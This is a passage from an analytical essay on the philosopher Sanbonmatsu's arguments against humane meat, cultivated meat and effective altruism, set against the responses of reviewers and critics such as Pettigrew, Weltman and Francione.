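His deeper answer is that killing the steer wrongs the animal, however gently the farmer does it. He and Singer clashed over this at a conference in Utrecht in 2012. By Sanbonmatsu's account, Singer suggested that animals have no strong preference to go on living. Sanbonmatsu told him afterwards that he had not proved this, and Singer replied that Sanbonmatsu had not proved the opposite. Sanbonmatsu thought only later to answer that Singer's whole position depends on animals lacking this preference, while his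 own does not.

The retort is less decisive than he thinks, because he relies on the opposite assumption when he calls the wish to live the one preference that all sentient beings share. His evidence is that animals will gnaw off a leg to escape a trap. Such an animal is clearly willing to suffer more now for the sake of something else, but it may only want to get free, without any idea of death.

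He could make a better argument that does not require the steer to know what death is. Cattle can live for about twenty years, so a steer killed at eighteen months loses most of a life that the farmer herself describes as good, and the better the farm, the more the steer loses. Bringing the steer into existence does not give her the right to kill him, just as parents may not kill a child because they brought the child into existence. Anyone who accepts this about children but denies it about cattle needs to explain the difference. Singer answers that people anticipate and plan for their futures. Sanbonmatsu replies that young children mostly live in the moment, and that their lives are no less valuable for it.

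That reply is strong enough to put the burden of proof on the farmer. But it does not establish how much a steer's death matters compared with a person's, or support Sanbonmatsu's remark to Robinson that he has not met one good argument for the other side in forty years.

Sanbonmatsu concludes that people should abolish the animal economy "in tandem with capitalism", in the words of KPFA's summary of its radio programme *Capitalism, the Animal Economy, and Meat Eating*. He told Robinson that everyone should move to a plant-based diet immediately, and that a mass movement must also remake the state and the basis of production. The moral argument supports changing diets more strongly than it supports ending capitalism, since companies can also profit from plant-based food.

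### How reviewers received The Omnivore's Deception

Most reviewers were sympathetic. Carol Gigliotti, a professor emerita at Emily Carr University, reviewed the book for the journal *Humanimalia* in August 2026 and used its thesis as her title, *There Is No Humane Meat*. Robinson called the book "beautifully clear and forceful". The activist and scholar Angela Davis said it offered the most compelling arguments yet for abolishing capitalist animal agriculture.

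Naydani was more critical in a review published on behalf of the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a charity that promotes the scientific study of welfare. She found the book engaging and its arguments compelling, but thought Sanbonmatsu treated diet as a personal choice and said too little about people who cannot easily give up animal products. He acknowledges that millions of people in poor countries keep animals because they have few other ways to make a living, but she says he offers them no solution. Her criticism is awkward for Sanbonmatsu, who had faulted Joy for writing about consumers. The two complaints are compatible, though, because a writer can believe that the system drives people's choices and still spend much of a book blaming them for choosing badly.

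She also objected that he names and criticises individual welfare scientists who have spent their careers trying to improve animals' lives, and she would prefer collaboration. Sanbonmatsu thinks such scientists help to make killing respectable. He may be right about some of the labels on supermarket meat, but a hen who gets out of a cage because of their research is better off, even if the research also helps the industry's reputation.

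Jon Hochschartner, an animal activist who grew up among locavores, liked the book more than he had expected. In *The Omnivore's Deception and cultivated meat* (2026), he calls it one of the best critiques of animal exploitation he has read in years. He thinks Sanbonmatsu spends too long on the locavores of the 2000s, whose farms could never have replaced factory farming, and gives little guidance on how to reach a world without slaughter. The closest thing to a strategy Hochschartner found was a discussion of William Lloyd Garrison, the American abolitionist who refused to support gradual steps against slavery. He points out that Garrison's movement was far more advanced than the animal movement is now.

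Sanbonmatsu writes that people have had principled arguments against killing animals for food for nearly 3,000 years, yet animals are now treated worse than ever, so a lack of sound moral theory is unlikely to be the cause of their treatment. Hochschartner agrees and asks what could make people more receptive to those arguments. Hochschartner's answer is technology, above all cultivated meat, which Sanbonmatsu has opposed for years.

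## How did he come to write about effective altruism, and what does he object to?

Sanbonmatsu's dispute with effective altruism began with a view he used to hold. He told Sentientism that he had read Singer's *Animal Liberation* and his essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer argues in the essay that someone who would ruin her clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should, for the same reason, give up luxuries to save children far away. Sanbonmatsu took this to mean that "we should all give 90% of our income", whereas the best-known pledge among effective altruists is to give 10%.

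Sanbonmatsu abandoned utilitarianism because he came to think it treats living beings "almost like vessels" that hold suffering and pleasure. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and replaces her with an equally contented one, total happiness stays the same, so a utilitarian who considers only the total has no objection. Sanbonmatsu replies that pleasure matters only because it is somebody's pleasure, and the first hen is dead. He still thinks consequences matter, but he thinks love and respect for persons do too, and he draws on Kant and on the feminist ethics of care, which starts from empathy and relationships. The hen example is a real problem for theories based only on total happiness, and Singer has grappled with it for decades.

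His other arguments on the podcast are weaker. He said a utilitarian would advise against love, since anyone who loves a cat will be devastated when it dies. But a utilitarian can also count the years before the cat's death, which most people who have lost a cat think were worth the grief. He also said that psychopaths make "wonderful utilitarians" because they can do the calculations without emotion. This is about half right. In 2018 the philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues reported that people who scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to accept harming one person to help several. But people who thought they should make sacrifices for strangers, which is mostly what effective altruists advocate, tended to score higher on empathy.

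### The campaign against "clean meat"

By 2019 he was arguing with other animal advocates about cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells and promoters then called "clean meat". On 2 March that year, he and Vasile Stanescu, who had written about locavores for the 2011 collection, debated Bruce Friedrich, the founder of the Good Food Institute, and Leah Garcés, the president of Mercy For Animals, in Berkeley, California. United Poultry Concerns' *Cell-Based Meat Debate from 2019 Conscious Eating Conference* (2025) gives the motion as "Cell-Based Meat is Good for Animals", which Friedrich and Garcés supported. United Poultry Concerns (2019) noted in its advertisement for the debate that some animal advocates were "raising red flags" about the technology.

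Friedrich argued that vegan advocacy had failed, since people were eating more meat per head than ever, and that cultivated meat could do more for animals. Sanbonmatsu and Stanescu answered that investors expected to sell it alongside ordinary meat. They also said that nobody had published a way to grow it without fetal bovine serum, which slaughterhouses collect from unborn calves, and that production might use enough energy to make it worse for the climate than farming. Singapore approved a serum-free process in 2023, so the objection about serum is out of date. Estimates of the climate effects still vary widely.

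Sanbonmatsu launched a website that spring to make the case at greater length. In *Clean Meat Hoax (Don't fall for it.)* (2019), he accused entrepreneurs, meat companies and animal welfare advocates, whom he called the "Clean Meat Lobby", of "perpetrating a fraud on the public". He wrote that the Good Food Institute had helped bring in money from Cargill, Tyson and Perdue, which wanted to sell a wider range of protein and had no plans to give up factory farming. He quoted the chief investment officer of New Crop Capital, a venture fund that Friedrich had founded, telling a possible partner, "We will be rich, no matter what." He also complained that the lobby was telling people they needed flesh just as plant-based food was becoming popular.

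This shows that investors hoped to make money. But a company can profit from a product that destroys its older business, as Netflix did when streaming replaced its DVDs, so the investments do not show whether cultivated meat would replace slaughter. "Fraud" is too strong a word for a forecast that may turn out wrong.

His deeper objection would apply even if the product succeeded. On Sentientism he said there is "no work being done" if people merely buy something tastier or cheaper, because they will go on holding animals in contempt. He also doubts that they would switch, since he thinks part of meat's appeal is the power over animals it represents. He is still glad that plant-based Beyond Meat burgers exist, as a "transitional object". This is a little inconsistent, because someone who buys one for the taste has not changed her view of animals either.

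The history of the working horse suggests that new technology can spare many animals even when people's attitudes to them don't change. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because farmers bought tractors and people bought cars. Few of these buyers had concluded that it was wrong to make a horse pull a plough, but millions fewer animals were born to do such work. On the other hand, Americans were eating far more chicken by 1960, as Sanbonmatsu would expect of people whose attitude to animals had stayed the same.

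Karen Davis contributed to his website without fully sharing his view. In United Poultry Concerns' *"Clean Meat" Hoax Website Now Posted* (2019), she wrote that she was "neither radically for nor against clean meat". She would welcome it if it kept large numbers of animals from being born into farming, but would find it depressing if it became one more item on the menu. Her position seems more sensible than his, since nobody knew which would happen.

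Nobody knows in 2026 either, because hardly anyone can buy cultivated meat. Singapore approved the first product in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but companies have struggled to make it cheaply and investment has fallen steeply since 2021. Several US states, beginning with Florida in 2024, have banned its sale. Florida's governor presented the ban as a defence of farmers and ranchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that cultivated meat props up animal farming. The slow progress is also awkward for Hochschartner, who puts his hopes in the technology.

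### How effective altruism came into it

The Good Food Institute connects this dispute to effective altruism. Animal Charity Evaluators, an effective altruism organisation that recommends animal charities to donors, named it a top charity in 2016. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grant-maker with close ties to the movement, has given the institute millions of dollars.

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, multiplying how much good an outcome would do by the probability of achieving it. By this measure, a grant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sparing a billion chickens a year is worth as much as sparing a million a year for certain. An animal sanctuary that cares for a few hundred rescued animals scores far lower. But the grant's value depends on the estimated probability, and someone with Sanbonmatsu's view of why people eat meat would estimate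 a much lower one.

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, the book that brought Sanbonmatsu into the debate about effective altruism, probably began as a project among animal advocates. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk in Oxford, Alice Crary (2020) said that her essay against effective altruism belonged to a collective project that had started that February at an animal law and policy summit in Miami. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) complained that effective altruists mostly act as if they had no serious critics. She went on to edit the book with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen.

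In a review also called *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the philosopher Daniel Weltman counts eleven of the seventeen chapters as being about animal ethics. Two of them attack the focus on cultivated meat and other meat substitutes, and the Good Food Institute in particular. Sanbonmatsu wrote about capitalism instead.

### "Effective Altruism and the Reified Mind"

To reify something is to treat "an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing" (*Reify This*, The Ideas Letter). Marxists think capitalism makes everyone do this. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the idea in 1923. The price of a shirt depends on what the factory paid the woman who sewed it, and on how badly she needed the job, but it looks like a property of the shirt, like its colour. Lukács thought that people who spend their lives among prices also come to see one another as quantities to calculate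 with. The English translation of his essay calls this outlook "the reified mind", the phrase in Sanbonmatsu's title.

Sanbonmatsu argues, in Weltman's summary, that effective altruism is enmeshed with capitalism and is itself a source of reification. A figure from another review helps to show what he might mean. In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew says that effective altruists expect £200,000 to prevent the deaths of fifty children, or £4,000 each. That figure reflects the world economy as well as malaria and bed nets, since saving a child's life costs so little only where her parents are too poor to pay for it themselves. A donor who looks only at the £4,000 may never ask why the parents are so poor.

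In the chapter, Sanbonmatsu says effective altruists misidentify the world's biggest problems, since the global poor suffer ill health "because of capitalist social relations". He also thinks they overvalue billionaires and financiers and undervalue grassroots activists. This last complaint was timely, because the book appeared a few months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's richest donors.

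The claim about ill health is too simple. Malaria killed people for thousands of years before capitalism, and rich capitalist countries have got rid of it. Sanbonmatsu is right that poverty largely determines who still dies of it. But a donor can believe this and still buy bed nets, just as a doctor can treat lung cancer while thinking that governments should ban cigarettes. To show that the calculation does harm, he would need evidence that making it leaves people less interested in changing the system.

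His sharpest example is sweatshops. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued in *Doing Good Better* (2015) that boycotting sweatshop goods hurts poor workers, because their other options are usually worse. Sanbonmatsu calls this position "morally repugnant" and blames a utilitarian ideology in which exploitation cannot count as a problem. MacAskill may have been wrong about the facts. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon followed nearly a thousand applicants for factory jobs in Ethiopia, some of whom got the jobs by lottery. Those who got jobs this way earned no more than those who lost the lottery, most quit within months, and they reported more serious health problems. But Blattman and Dercon learned this by measuring outcomes, so the example does not show that quantitative reasoning hides exploitation.

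Sanbonmatsu also predicts that effective altruists will go on reporting progress against poverty or malaria "right up to the moment when the entire system collapses". The progress is considerable, with deaths of children under five falling from about 13 million in 1990 to fewer than 5 million in 2022. He could still be right about the collapse. An ecological disaster on that scale would undo the gains, and a yearly count of deaths prevented would give little warning of it.

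Although Pettigrew has donated to EA-recommended charities for years, he takes this kind of argument seriously. Effective altruists usually say that they are in no position to change the social system. He points out that, by their own method, they need only a small chance of success if the benefit would be large enough. They already reason this way when they fund work that makes human extinction very slightly less likely, based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Revolutions can go terribly wrong, but so can a very long future. Pettigrew concludes that reformers and revolutionaries can both be rational on the present evidence, and he suggests that effective altruists study communes and other small experiments to gather more. He is writing about the volume as a whole and never mentions Sanbonmatsu's chapter, but his argument is the best defence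 of it that any reviewer has offered. It does, however, rely on the kind of calculation that Sanbonmatsu distrusts.

Weltman discusses the chapter briefly and favourably. He says that it explains difficult ideas clearly and is the only chapter to treat longtermism in detail, though the book's coda, written by its three editors, is entirely about longtermism. His main criticism is that contributors throughout the volume hardly engage with effective altruists' published replies to objections like theirs.

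Many longtermists worry about artificial intelligence. Sanbonmatsu told Sentientism that he disagrees "with the idea that machines are ever going to become conscious or sentient", because he thinks consciousness is neither information nor a physical process. In the *Anthropos* interview, he called love of the machine "the flipside of our hatred of 'the animal'".

### Counting individuals

In interviews, Sanbonmatsu objects more directly to effective altruism's arithmetic. He told Sentientism that effective altruists tend towards quantitative reasoning, and that "the individual just really gets shoved under the bus".

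Other contributors to the book give examples of what he may have in mind. Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a companion pig. Carol Adams defends Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease, though he later said this was probably not the best use of the money. Pettigrew, who watched his grandmother suffer in a nursing home for ten years, finds Singer's doubts understandable. At about £800 a week, five years of care costs as much as preventing the deaths of fifty children.

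He also disputes that effective altruists are cold. In his experience, they feel about strangers roughly as other people feel about their families, an attitude the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls "levelling-up impartiality". Someone who cares that much about everyone but cannot help everyone has to choose, and the children who die because the money went elsewhere are individuals too.

This is a strong reply to Sanbonmatsu, who told Sentientism that people are capable of a "cosmic empathy" extending even to creatures on other planets. Empathy of that kind doesn't determine how to use a limited sum of money. He also uses numbers himself to convey how much killing there is. His objection to vessels still holds, because it concerns whether one life can replace another. But a firefighter who goes to the room with five people instead of the room with one need not think any of them replaceable.

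Pettigrew concedes a related but more damaging point. Effective altruists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in perfect health, and they put much more effort into maximising these than into asking people what they want. The figures do not reflect a villager's preference for a school over a clinic. The movement has not ignored the problem, since the charity evaluator GiveWell long recommended a charity that gives cash to poor families. Animals cannot show their preferences by spending money, however, so animal advocates of every kind have to guess what they want.

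### Reform and the decision to kill

Much EA money for animals goes to campaigns for better conditions, such as those to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sanbonmatsu told *Anthropos* that animals' suffering "is merely a consequence of the prior decision to kill". He thinks that once people regard a pig as a disposable thing, they will inevitably make it suffer, so a campaign against suffering does not address the cause. He also says that attacking factory farms makes smaller farms look respectable, and that welfare reform is "fundamentally incompatible" with animal liberation.

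The decision to kill explains less than he wants it to. Farmers intend to kill both caged hens and hens kept in a field, but the caged hens have far worse lives. His claim about respectability is more plausible and has some support elsewhere in the book. Andrew deCoriolis and his co-authors describe animal charities teaching Indian shoppers that cage-free eggs are the kind choice. Those eggs also come from factory farms and are only slightly better than ordinary factory eggs, while hens in traditional Indian flocks roam freely all their lives. Effective altruists can easily accept this example, because the campaign fails by their own standard, and they could respond by running different campaigns in India.

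Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers, criticises the book from the other direction. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, he complains that most of the contributors never call for an end to all animal use, and that many simply want the money to go to them. This hardly applies to Sanbonmatsu, who has called for abolition for years. The two differ more over how to achieve it. Francione calculates that if each of the world's 90 million vegans converted one person a year, and the converts did the same, everyone would be vegan in about seven years, though he admits this is unlikely. Sanbonmatsu thinks changing diets is not enough, because a vegan world could still clear forests for palm oil and leave orangutans homeless.

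### Who gets the money

Sanbonmatsu also blames effective altruists for damage to the animal movement. He told *Anthropos* that the movement's EA-backed welfarist wing is mostly upper middle-class, male and white, and that it has "stifled grassroots animal advocacy" and silenced many women.

Two activists in the book offer some evidence that such a movement can misjudge what poorer people need. Brenda Sanders works in Black communities in the United States, and Simone de Lima writes about Brazil. According to Pettigrew, both say campaigns for imitation meat do little for people who cannot afford it or have no supermarket nearby that sells it. Pettigrew accepts that local activists often know things like this that funders miss, but he doubts that local knowledge can replace evidence about what works, since the causes of social problems are hard to see even for the people those problems hurt.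 Weltman has a similar difficulty with Sanders's chapter, because Sanders says outsiders cannot judge her work properly but does not make clear how effective she thinks it is.

A funder does not silence a small group by turning it down, since the group is no poorer than before. Such groups would be harmed if their existing donors followed the EA ratings and moved their money, or if activists changed their message to qualify for grants. Both are plausible, but accounts of who went unfunded cannot show how often either happened.

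Francione gives a reason to doubt that effective altruists started the trend. He advised PETA, the American animal rights group, without charge until the mid-1990s. In the early 1980s it worked out of its founders' apartment and had volunteer chapters around the country. By his account, it dropped the grassroots work as it grew into a multimillion-dollar organisation in the later 1980s and 1990s, more than ten years before effective altruism existed. Francione has his own disagreements with effective altruism, and says he is proud that Animal Charity Evaluators has criticised him. But he agrees with Sanbonmatsu that the big charities crowd out other voices, and he thinks effective altruist money only strengthened charities that already dominated animal advocacy.
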